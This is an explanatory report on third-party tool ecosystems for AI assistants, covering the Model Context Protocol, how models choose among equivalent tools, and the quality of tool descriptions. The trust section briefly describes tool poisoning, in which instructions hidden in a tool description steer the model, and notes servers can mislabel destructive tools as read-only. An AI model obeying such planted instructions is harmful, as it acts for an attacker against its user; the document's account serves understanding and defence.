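# Plugin and tool ecosystems for large language models: trust, documentation and the risks of third-party APIs chosen by a model

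## What is a third-party tool, and how does an assistant come to use one?

A large language model produces text. By itself it cannot check a train time, read a calendar or book a flight, because those jobs need live data or access to an account. Makers of AI assistants therefore give the model tools. A tool is an operation, usually a call to an outside service, that the model can request by name and the software around it then runs. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is the whole application the user talks to, including both the model and that software. A tool is third-party when someone other than the assistant's maker wrote it, such as an airline, a bank or a hobbyist.

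Claude and ChatGPT both accept third-party tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The developer writes a program called a server, which runs on the developer's machines or on the user's computer. The server gives the assistant a list of its tools and runs them when the assistant calls them.

### A tool call, step by step

Suppose a user has connected a weather server and asks whether to take an umbrella in New York. The current specification page on the subject, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines the messages that pass between assistant and server:

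1. The assistant sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a definition of each tool it offers.
2. The assistant puts these definitions into the model's context, the text the model works from when it produces its next words. The user's question is in the same context.
3. The model produces a request in place of an answer. It names the tool, `get_weather`, and gives an argument, the location "New York".
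4. The assistant passes the request to the server as a `tools/call` message. The server runs its code and sends back a result: 72°F, partly cloudy.
5. The assistant adds the result to the context, and the model either writes its answer or requests another tool.

The standard covers only the communication between the assistant and the server. The assistant's maker decides how to use the model and how to manage the context it receives, so step 2 can differ between assistants. One assistant might load every definition at the start of a conversation, while another might load only a few.

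The model never runs a tool itself or sees the tool's code. It sees only the definition before the call and the result after it. The specification lets a server change its list of tools over time, and the list in the specification's weather example has a suggested storage time of five minutes. The definitions a user relies on may therefore differ from those the server provided when the user first connected it.

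The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on the conversation, without the user naming one. Under the specification, a person "should" always be able to refuse a call, but in a technical standard that word marks a recommendation, not a requirement.

### What a tool definition contains

The definition below combines the specification's weather example with the annotations for the same tool in the documentation of mcp-use, an open-source framework for building servers.

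| Part | In the example | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `get_weather` | The identifier, which need only be unique within the developer's own server |
| Description | "Get current weather information for a location" | All of it, in free text |
| Input schema | One required text field, `location`, with the note "City name or zip code" | Which fields to ask for, and the note on each; a general standard, JSON Schema, sets the format |
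| Annotations | `readOnlyHint: true`, `openWorldHint: true` | Whether each label is true or false; the protocol fixes what the labels mean |

The developer wrote every part that describes this particular tool. Model Context Protocol's official tutorial, *Build an MCP server*, shows how simple this is. In its Python version, the developer writes an ordinary function with a short comment under the function's name, and a software library turns that comment into the tool description. The body of the function, which fetches data from the US National Weather Service, stays on the server. If the developer changed the body but not the comment, the model would receive the same description as before.

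An assistant may act directly on a tool's annotations. Besides an optional display title, these are four yes-or-no labels covering whether the tool leaves its surroundings unchanged, whether any change it makes could be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with an open-ended outside world. An assistant might skip its confirmation prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. If a tool has no annotations, the protocol assumes the riskier answer for all four labels. Taken literally, this means the specification's own weather example, which has no annotations, counts as potentially destructive.

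The people who designed these labels disagreed about whether they were worth having. A blog post by the protocol's maintainers, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes the debate. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, asked what use an assistant could make of a flag it could not trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, wanted assistants to ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The compromise was to call every annotation a "hint" and to require assistants to distrust hints unless the server is trusted. The post explains that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. It also concedes that most assistants trust any server that has been installed, so the rule has little effect.

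### The parties and what each can see

A tool call involves four parties: the user, the assistant's maker, the tool's developer, and whoever runs the catalogue where the user found the tool.

The maker's software has access to the most information. It holds the conversation, the definitions, the calls and the results, and it controls how much of this the user sees. The developer is meant to see far less, although only the developer knows what happens to the data it receives. One of the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The developer receives the arguments the model fills in, but also chooses which arguments to ask for, so a weather tool with an extra field for "reason for travel" might well be given one. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) noted in *LLM Platform Security*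 that, with an earlier generation of ChatGPT tools, the platform could also add the user's country and state to a request even if the user had not mentioned them.

Some catalogues of tools are directories, which belong to an assistant's maker and have admission rules. Others are registries, open indexes that list what developers submit with little or no review. Developers give a directory's operator material to inspect, which at OpenAI includes connection details and, for tools that need a login, a demonstration account. A registry entry may contain only a name, a software package and perhaps a description.

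The user usually sees the least information about a tool. MCP gives each tool an optional title and icons for display, and an assistant can show the user those and give the description only to the model. The specification advises assistants to make clear which tools the model has and to ask the user before operations go ahead, but MCP's maintainers wrote in March 2026 that no MCP assistant displayed annotations in its approval prompts. When users first connect a service, OpenAI shows them the kinds of data the service may receive and the service's privacy policy, but not the tool description that the model relies on.

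### From ChatGPT plugins to a shared directory

The first large ecosystem of this kind began in March 2023, when OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT. Each plugin came with a file containing separate descriptions for people and for the model, in fields named `description_for_human` and `description_for_model`. The format did not require the two descriptions to match, but in the file that Iqbal and colleagues reproduce, from the travel site Kayak, they differ only by a full stop.

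OpenAI later replaced plugins in that form with "Actions", which are similar in structure but embedded in GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build. Plugins and Actions both belonged to one company's product. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presents a standard, MCP, meant to remove the need for a custom connection to every new data source. A developer who writes one MCP server can offer it to any assistant that supports the standard. In December 2025 MCP passed to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, so that no single vendor would control it.

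OpenAI adopted the same standard for its next attempt. It introduced "apps" in ChatGPT in autumn 2025, then opened a directory and began taking submissions on 17 December (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). At that point, users started an app by typing its name or picking it from a menu. OpenAI was also experimenting with bringing up apps unprompted, based on the conversation and the user's habits.

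MCP's largest revision came on 28 July 2026. According to the release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), each request now carries everything a server needs to answer it, so an operator can spread traffic over many machines. Assistants can also now store lists of tools for a stated time. The revision also set up a formal system of extensions, including MCP Apps, which lets a server display its own interactive panels inside the conversation.

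The newest addition is the skill, a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an assistant loads when a task seems to need it. By 24 November 2026, servers could supply skills to Claude alongside their tools in a public beta, which Anthropic described in *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). A skill can tell the model how to do a whole job, so developers can give it much more instruction than a tool description allows.

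The terminology has changed, and a ChatGPT plugin in 2026 has little in common with one from 2023. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* now use "plugin" for a package that may contain an MCP server, skills or both, and the company lists these packages in one directory shared by ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Anthropic lists MCP servers in a directory of "connectors".

### How large the ecosystem is

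In June 2023 Iqbal and colleagues found 268 plugins in OpenAI's store. Current figures are far larger, but they count different things.

The broadest count covers registry entries. On 5 December 2026 the tracking site behind AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* showed 78,140 listings after removing duplicates, nearly all from the official MCP Registry. A listing does not show that a tool works or that anyone uses it. Only 24,806 of the listings named a package whose downloads the site could measure, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of the 99 million installs it measured over 30 days. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), Guo, Hao and colleagues gathered 17,630 entries from six unofficial marketplaces, but only 8,060 servers remained after they removed placeholders, inactive copies and projects with no code to run.

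Directories are much smaller. Claude's listed more than 950 MCP servers on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A November news report, *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026), gives a figure of over 10,000 connectors available for Claude. The two figures more likely count different things than reflect a tenfold rise in four months, and the July figure is the safer guide to what the directory lists. The security firm Censys scanned the public internet and found 12,520 exposed MCP services in late April 2026, according to *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026). Such a scan misses servers that run on users' own computers.

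Activity has grown faster than any of these. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, report more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits, which programmers use to build servers and assistants, in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Automated systems download these kits repeatedly, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people use tools. Tool calls are a better measure of use, though the public figure is only a ratio. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August 2026 were at 98 times the January level. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the potential audience at 1.2 billion weekly users, but doesn't state how many of them have added a plugin.

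### Four things a user takes on trust

Someone who connects the weather server relies on its developer in four separate ways.

- Who the developer is. A server's name proves nothing, since the MCP specification warns that two servers may share one. OpenAI accepts plugins only from people and organisations whose identity it has verified.
- What the tool does. The description promises current weather for a location, and the user expects the code to deliver that, from a sound source and for the right city.
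- What else it does. The same code might store each location it receives, sell the list, or change something on the user's machine. The description would then be true as far as it went.
- That its text will not steer the model. The definition sits in the same context as the user's request, and models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from instructions that someone else has planted. A developer might word a description to attract more calls than the tool deserves. An attacker might hide orders in it, a technique known as tool poisoning.

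Good evidence on one of these points may be no help with another. A developer's identity, for example, doesn't establish whether a tool is honest, since a verified company may collect data it has not disclosed and an anonymous hobbyist may publish an honest tool. Each point also needs a different check. Documents can establish identity, and any user can make a few trial calls to see whether the forecast is right. Finding out what else the tool does requires reading the server's code or watching what it sends and stores, which is seldom possible when the server runs on the developer's machines. Anyone who can obtain a tool's definition can read it, but predicting whether the wording will sway a model is hard from reading alone and usually takes an experiment.

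## How does a model choose between tools that do the same job?

Many third-party tools duplicate one another. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) counted 639 listings for tools that get the weather and 288 for tools that send an email across five MCP registries. When an assistant has several tools for the same job, the developer of the one the model picks receives the call, the data in it and any fee.

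### From a full catalogue to one call

An assistant narrows the field in up to three stages.

| Stage | Who or what chooses | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting a plugin | The user, sometimes after a suggestion in the conversation | The directory listing, with any popularity ranking or badge |
| Searching the connected tools | A search program | Names, descriptions and notes on the input fields |
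| Picking one tool | The model | The definitions in its context, and the conversation |

With only a few tools, the assistant skips the search and puts every definition into the model's context. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, its guide for developers who build on Claude, recommends this for fewer than ten tools. For larger collections the guide describes these steps:

1. The developer marks most tools as "deferred", which keeps their definitions out of the context. Three to five heavily used tools stay in.
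2. When a request needs something else, Claude writes a search query, such as "weather".
3. Anthropic's servers compare the query with the name, description, argument names and argument descriptions of up to 10,000 deferred tools.
4. The search returns the best matches, five at most unless Claude asks for more, and their full definitions enter the context.
5. Claude picks one and calls it.

Anthropic's built-in tool search matches words. One version looks for a text pattern, and the other uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by how many of the query's words they contain, giving rare words more weight. Developers can substitute a search based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The search program computes one list for the request and one for each tool description, then returns the tools whose lists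 are closest to the request's. "Will I need an umbrella?" shares no words with "Get current weather information for a location", but their embeddings should be fairly close.

OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a version in which the model at first sees only the name and description of each server. The individual tools stay hidden until the model decides to load them, so it might never load a weather tool from a server described as "travel services".

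The tool's code plays no part in the choice at any stage. Neither do its failure rate and its developer's record, unless the platform adds them, and platforms mostly add measures of popularity. Anthropic ranks the connectors in its directory by usage. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a "Popular" category and a badge for plugins that OpenAI has reviewed for quality and reliability. The category and badge help people who are browsing. For the model's own choice, OpenAI's *User Interaction* listed four inputs as of November 2025: the conversation so far, any mention of the brand, the text the developer supplied, and whether the user had already connected the app. It also mentioned past usage, without explaining how ChatGPT takes it into account. From these inputs, a model could detect that a tool failed earlier in the same conversation, but not how often it fails across users.

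### Measuring an uneven choice

If five tools are equally good, a fair process would give each about a fifth of the calls. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how far models depart from that split. They grouped real services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs (the interfaces through which programs call outside services), into ten clusters of five that perform the same task, such as weather forecasting or translation. They compared embeddings to propose each cluster, used GPT-4 to flag services that did not belong, and checked the results by hand. For each cluster, they prepared 100 requests that all five services could answer.

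Each model received every request five times, with the list of services rotated so that each service came first once. That gave 500 choices per cluster, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment three times.

Their measure is the total variation distance between the actual selection shares and an even split. For *K* tools with shares *P*₁ to *P*ₖ, it is

δ = ½ × (|*P*₁ − 1/*K*| + … + |*P*ₖ − 1/*K*|)

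Suppose five equivalent weather tools have the following shares:

| Tool | Selection share | Difference from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30 points |
| B | 20% | 0 |
| C | 15% | 5 |
| D | 10% | 10 |
| E | 5% | 15 |

The differences add up to 60 points, and half of that is 30 points, or a score of 0.30. For the shares to be even, 30% of all calls would have to move, with tool A losing 30 points and C, D and E gaining 5, 10 and 15. The total is halved because it counts each moved call twice, once for the tool that loses it and once for the tool that gains it. If one of the five tools took every call, the score would be 0.80.

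Blankenstein and colleagues applied the formula separately to the services and to positions in the list, then averaged the two results to get a combined score.

| Model | Bias towards a service | Bias towards a position | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
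| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |

The researchers conclude from the combined scores that roughly 30–40% of selections would have to be redistributed. This reading is loose because the combined score averages two kinds of unevenness. The first column, which shows that between 25% and 37% of calls would have to go to a different service, is a better measure of what developers lose. Position bias favours no particular developer as long as the order keeps changing, and an assistant's maker can easily ensure that by shuffling the list. If the assistant always loads its servers in the same order, the developer at the top benefits every time.

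The averages combine tasks with very different results. For geocoding, which turns addresses into map coordinates, every model concentrated on one service, and some services received ten times as many calls as others. For identifying the language of a text, calls were spread more evenly. Where no service stood out, the models tended to follow the order of the list. Five of the seven models also favoured broadly the same services, so a developer whose service one model rarely chooses can't count on another model to make up the lost calls.

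### Why some tools win

Blankenstein and colleagues looked for causes in three ways, first by trying to predict each service's share from seven features, including its age, the length of its text and its number of input fields. The best predictor was how closely the description matched the requests in meaning, but its correlation with share was only 0.41 for Qwen3, 0.33 for Gemini and indistinguishable from zero for GPT-4.1 mini. Together, the seven features explained less than 40% of the variation in share for each model.

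Changing the text gave clearer results. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular services in each cluster, Gemini's shares shifted by 0.34 on average, on the same scale as above. In some clusters the two services switched ranks, while in others little changed. Replacing names with random characters had a smaller and less predictable effect.

Finally, they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on text that repeatedly mentioned one language-detection service. The text ran to about 3.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A service that many web pages discuss may therefore start with an advantage that rivals cannot match by editing their listings. But 12.8% is still below an even share, so exposure in training explains only part of the pattern.

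The proposed remedy uses a second, smaller model to select every tool that could handle the request, and a program then picks one of those at random. In a test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the tools the smaller model selected were suitable, though it wrongly rejected about 11% of the suitable ones. The combined bias score fell from 0.380 to 0.094.

Choosing at random among tools that match the task is better for users only if the tools are equally good. The study matched services by task and did not compare their accuracy, speed or price. If one of five weather services is often wrong, a random draw still sends it a fifth of the requests. The filter also relies on the developers' own descriptions, so a tool falsely described as doing the job would get a full share. Neither the models nor the filter can judge reliability from text alone, but a platform that kept records of failures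 could weight the draw towards reliable tools.

### Newer models

The models tested in *BiasBusters* are now old. Li and colleagues ran a related test in August and September 2026 on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They built their own tools, identical except for one element (the server name, tool name, description or input schema), and offered them for the same 50 requests in each of five tasks.

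The input schema, which tells the model how to fill in a call, had the largest and most consistent effect. In a choice between two email tools, renaming the field `to` as `recipient_id` cut that tool's selection share to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it `receiver` left the share at 35–51%. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a request for an account number rather than an email address. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same explanatory note on the field, which is consistent with that explanation. Models also favoured tools with separate fields over tools that bundled the same inputs into one. For filing a bug report, they picked the version with separate fields at least 93% of the time.

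This seems to conflict with *BiasBusters*, where changes to the parameters mattered least. However, Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the notes that explain each field, while Li and colleagues changed the fields' names and structure.

When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five newer models picked the first in the list at least 92% of the time. The same model can favour different positions in different tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second of two equivalent listings in *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) but the first in Li and colleagues' tests. A difference in what the tools can do outweighs position. When a request involved copying in a second person and only one email tool had a field for that, every model chose that tool, even when it came second.

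Models also differ enough in their preferences to be identified by them. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offered models 20 sets of equivalent tools, in random order and with descriptions of similar length, and recorded 50 choices per set. Using only those counts, they could distinguish every pair among 36 open models and every pair among nine OpenAI models. Two models can have the same favourite in most sets and still differ in how often they pick it. Some of the tools had the names of familiar products such as Gmail and Outlook, which may be why names were informative in this study but had little effect in the one by Li and colleagues, where the alternatives were mostly plain variants.

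Both the 2025 models and the mid-range models of 2026 choose unevenly between tools that do the same job. It is unknown how unevenly the strongest assistants choose, because none of these studies covers the most capable current models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Li and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum.

### How extra tools get in the way

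Adding a tool can make an assistant worse at a job it could already do. Microsoft researchers call this tool-space interference, in which tools that work well alone make the whole system less successful when they are present together. For *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, they launched and inspected 1,470 servers from two registries.

Shared names are the simplest problem. The survey found 775 tools whose names collided with a tool on another server, and 32 servers offered a tool called `search`. If two such servers run in one assistant, the name alone doesn't identify which tool the model is calling. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, avoids this by adding a unique prefix to each name, while OpenAI's software kit for building agents stops with an error. Names can also clash with an assistant's built-in features. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Responses API returns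 500 when combining tool_search + web_search*, a programmer describes requests that failed every time a tool was named `web`. Similar names, such as `web_search`, `websearch` and `search_web`, cause no error, but the model may pick one when the user expected another.

An assistant that switches between tools for the same job can lose track of the state of its work, even when each one works. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that can already reach GitHub, a site for sharing code, through a web browser and typed commands. Adding GitHub's MCP server gives it a third route for every GitHub task. If the assistant switches to a different version of the code in the browser, the command line still shows the old one. Permission to use the server also doesn't log the browser in.

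Tool definitions also take up room in the context. Anthropic says that the definitions from five common work servers, including GitHub and Slack, use about 55,000 tokens before Claude has done anything, and that Claude picks the right tool less reliably once it has more than 30 to 50 available. Results can take up even more room. Half of the tools that Microsoft's researchers managed to run returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one averaged 557,766, which is more than fits in GPT-5's context window.

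In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model with every tool definition in context picked the correct tool 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% from 640. On a separate catalogue of Alibaba Cloud's tools, the definitions no longer fitted in the context at 752 tools. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy also fell when researchers added tools that resembled those already present.

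Searching for relevant tools first leaves the model with fewer to choose from. A 2026 article, *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI*, reports OpenAI's own test on 250 tasks with 36 servers connected, in which tool search cut token use by 47% with no loss of accuracy. In much larger catalogues, the search may miss the right tool, and the model then can't choose it. Across 3,616 Alibaba Cloud tools, the model ended up with the right one in 70.6% to 81.6% of cases, depending on the search method. *Toollery* (2026) reports that in a search over roughly 79,000 skills, the top result was correct 55% of the time with BM25 and 74% with a search model built for the purpose.

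*FitText* (2026) found in its tests that a better method of searching for tools greatly raised the share of tasks completed, while a stronger planning model made little difference. An assistant's maker may therefore gain more from improving the search than from upgrading the model, at least when the catalogue is large.

### Whether the model calls a tool at all

A model can also answer without calling a tool, and small changes in the user's wording affect how often it does so. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave six open models questions on molecules, networks, music, tables and mathematics. Each question came in five wordings, and the models had tools that could answer it or help with it.

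In one case, Qwen3-8B was asked in five wordings how many non-hydrogen atoms a molecule contains. It called the counting tool for four of them and was right each time. With the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself instead of calling the tool and got the answer wrong.

Rewording the instructions sometimes greatly changed how often a model called a tool, though no single wording was bad for every model. On the network questions, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in nearly every run under one wording and in fewer than a third under another. The larger Qwen2.5-72B called one in at most 3% of runs when the instructions asked for the answer alone, and in at least 61% under the other wordings.

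The effect on accuracy follows from simple arithmetic. If *c* is the share of runs with a call, then

accuracy = accuracy without a call + *c* × (accuracy with a call − accuracy without)

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when it uses a tool and 50% when it doesn't. If a rewording makes it use the tool 50% of the time instead of 90%, its accuracy drops from about 93% to 74%, although the tool works as before.

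Changing how an assistant presents its tools can remove much of this variation. In most of the experiments, the models requested tools by writing a line of plain text. When three of them used their built-in format for tool calls, they called a tool in every run on the molecule questions, whatever the wording. Describing the tools differently had nearly the same effect. But even with the built-in format, Mistral-Small-24B's call rate on table questions ranged from 28% to 90% when the tools returned only intermediate values. The models all had between 4 and 72 billion parameters, and several larger Qwen3 models called a tool under almost every wording, so these ranges may overstate the problem in ChatGPT or Claude.

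OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* advises developers to test when the model chooses their tool before they publish it, using requests that name the product, requests that only describe the result the user wants, and requests that a different tool should handle.

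## How clear are tool descriptions, and what do poor ones cost?

A model cannot inspect a tool, so it has to infer whatever the developer left out of the definition. Most developers leave out a lot, and some descriptions are also false. Fuller descriptions help models finish more tasks, but the improvement is smaller than the high defect counts would suggest, and the extra text takes up context that the model needs for its work.

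### What a usable description contains

To establish what developers ought to write, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, compared Anthropic's documentation with 15 tutorials, articles, blog posts and online discussions. They arrived at six components:

- Purpose: what the tool does and what it returns.
- Guidelines: when to use the tool, and how.
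- Limitations: cases in which it fails or works less well.
- Parameter explanation: what each input means, beyond its data type.
- Examples of correct use.
- Length: at least three or four sentences, and more for a complex tool.

Nine of the 15 sources mention purpose and eight mention parameters, but only two mention limitations.

*97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken* (Tiwari, 2026) shows how to repair a poor description. The example comes from tools Tiwari has tested, with the names changed.

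| Part | Poor version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `panel_runner` | `run_research_panel` |
| Purpose | "Panel runner." | "Run a customer research panel against a target audience" |
| Results | None | Response breakdowns for each question |
| When to use it | None | "Use for new survey questions" |
| When to use another tool | None | Points to `get_panel_results` for a panel that has already run |

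The poor version has no verb, so a model asked to survey some customers has little to connect the request to the tool. The repaired version also names the tool a model is most likely to confuse with this one. It still doesn't state any limitations, such as how long a panel takes.

Parameters need clear descriptions too. In another of Tiwari's examples, the tool `get_issue` has a text field called `issueId` with no explanation. A model may try "1234" when the server expects "PROJ-1234". Adding one note to the field fixes this: "Issue key in PROJ-123 form, as returned by list_issues." The second half of the note identifies where the model can find a valid value.

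Some tool limitations are impossible to guess. Hasan and colleagues tried a stock-price tool that omits the end date from its results and returns nothing when the start and end dates are the same. Without a warning, a model could easily conclude that no price exists for the requested day.

### How many descriptions fall short

Hasan and colleagues collected the definitions of 856 tools by sending a `tools/list` request to 103 servers. Organisations such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft maintain 23 of these servers, and the open-source community maintains the rest. Three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3 30B) scored every description from 1 to 5 on each component. An average below 3 counted as a defect, or "smell", a programmers' word for a sign of poor quality that may cause a failure.

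| Defect | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Limitations missing or vague | 89.8% |
| Little or no guidance on when and how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Parameters poorly explained | 84.3% |
| Text too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Examples missing or poor | 77.9% |
| Purpose unclear | 56.0% |

Only 25 tools had no defect, and the other 97.1% had at least one. The official servers did not score significantly better than the community ones on any component. The full description of PayPal's tool for creating invoices, for example, was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Tiwari's article, which appeared after Hasan and colleagues revised their paper on 31 May 2026, gives the same main figures.

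The 97.1% figure overstates the problem, because a description counts as flawed if it fails any one of six criteria, and some simple tools have few limitations to state. The standard for purpose is also strict. A tool called `airbnb_search` scored 3, 2 and 3, an average of 2.7, so it counts among the 56% with an unclear purpose even though its name gives a fair idea of what it does. The lack of guidance on use is more serious. While 44% of the tools passed on purpose, only 10.4% passed on both purpose and guidelines. A model needs the guidelines most when several tools look alike.

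Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, studied a much larger sample of 10,831 servers, gathered from five public sites in March 2025. They used GPT-4o mini to compare each description with the tool's source code, then sorted the problems into 18 types under four headings.

| Dimension | Types of defect | Most frequent defect | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality (what the tool is for and when to call it) | 4 | Repeated tool names | 7,894 |
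| Accuracy (whether text and code agree) | 6 | Wrong meaning for a parameter | 3,449 |
| Completeness | 4 | No description of what the tool returns | 3,093 |
| Conciseness | 4 | Irrelevant detail | 2,904 |

A repeated name does harm only when the same assistant has access to two tools with that name. The accuracy defects are more serious because they include false descriptions.

Hasan and colleagues found poorly explained parameters in 84.3% of tools, while Wang and colleagues recorded 1,285 cases of parameters with no description, equal to about 12% of the number of servers. The figures differ partly because Hasan and colleagues counted weak explanations as well as missing ones. The studies also used different samples and units. Neither figure reliably estimates how many tools a model would struggle to use.

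Both studies used models to grade tool descriptions. Hasan and colleagues defend this choice because models are the readers of such descriptions. Their three graders agreed well on five components and moderately on examples, but this shows only that they applied the scoring guide in similar ways, not that a tool with a low score will fail in use. Wang and colleagues relied on a single model for their labels and did not report checking them against human judgement. A better test is to have a model use the descriptions to carry out a task.

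### What fuller descriptions gain and cost

A vague description can waste money without causing an error. Hasan and colleagues describe a stock-price tool whose description mentioned "start" and "end" but did not give the exact field names or the date format. In their scenario, a model asked about one month falls back on a broader setting and downloads several years of prices. The answer may still be right, but it takes longer and uses far more tokens than necessary.

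The team measured the effect of better descriptions using MCP-Universe, a set of 231 tasks in six areas, including finance and web search, with programs that check the results. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the tool descriptions. The team also ran the tools on sample requests, including some they expected to fail, so that the new descriptions could include real examples and limitations. Four models then attempted the tasks.

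| Model | Success, original text | Success, new text | Steps per task, original text | Steps per task, new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The new text raised the success rate by a median of 5.85 percentage points and the number of steps by a median of 67%. More steps mean more calls to the model, which take more time and money. The models also passed about 15% more of the individual checks within each task, so the new text helped somewhat even on tasks they failed.

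Some of the comparisons behind these medians are weaker than others. For three of the models, Hasan and colleagues took the "before" figures from the benchmark's original paper, so other differences between the two sets of runs may explain part of the change. Only Qwen3-Next was tested with both the old and new descriptions under the same conditions. It solved 36 tasks with the old descriptions and 49 with the new ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.02).

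Qwen3-Next also used fewer steps on average, which suggests that better descriptions don't always add steps. Because of its smaller context window, it received a shorter rewrite without parameter explanations or examples, so the length of the descriptions may explain the other models' extra steps. However, the lower average is hard to reconcile with a separate breakdown in the paper, which shows about 74% of Qwen3-Next's tasks taking more steps than before.

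Success declined in four of the 24 combinations of model and area, or 16.67%. This is too little evidence for Tiwari's claim that a rewrite has a one-in-six chance of making things worse. In three of the four declines, the model solved only one task fewer. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 solved 10 web-search tasks instead of 15, but the researchers had also switched search servers because the original allowed too few free queries. The largest gains were much bigger than these losses. All four models improved in finance, where Qwen3-Coder's success rate rose from 40% to 72.5%.

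Fuller descriptions also take up more of the context before the model takes its first step. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) covers 399 pieces of developer feedback on MCP, including complaints that tools failed because their descriptions were too long. It also reports prompts of about 11,700 tokens, with MCP instructions making up 40% of the tokens.

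Tool search reduces the room that tool descriptions take up in a conversation, so a long note on a parameter takes up none if the conversation never involves that tool. According to *MCP Tool Search Goes Default* (2026), the command-line version of Codex now uses tool search by default for MCP tools.

### Which parts a developer can leave out

If every sentence has a drawback, a developer needs to know which ones help enough to keep. Hasan and colleagues repeated five of their experiments with parts of the new text removed. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

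| Text in the description | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Maps, GPT-4.1 | Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 57.5% | 31.0% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| All except examples | 55.0% | 26.7% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.4% |
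| Purpose and examples | 62.5% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
| Purpose and parameters | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.1% | 15.8% | 18.2% |

No combination of description parts was best everywhere. Examples are the safest part to drop, since removing them made no statistically significant difference in any of the five experiments. But each experiment had only 19 to 55 tasks, too few to detect a modest loss. GLM-4.5 solved ten web-search tasks with examples and seven without them.

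Explaining the parameters added little to a description that otherwise stated only the tool's purpose. This may be because the input schema already gives the model each field's name and type. If so, explaining a parameter would be worthwhile mainly where its name and type leave something out, as with Tiwari's issue keys.

The finance result shows why a shorter description can be better. The guidelines for the stock-price tool included a precise instruction to set the end date one day later than expected. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the limitations, which mentioned a contradiction that "requires disambiguation" but did not resolve it. Hasan and colleagues suggest that this vague warning weakened the useful instruction. Developers who use a model to expand their descriptions should check each new sentence against what the tool does and delete any that would not help with a call.

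### Clear text also attracts calls

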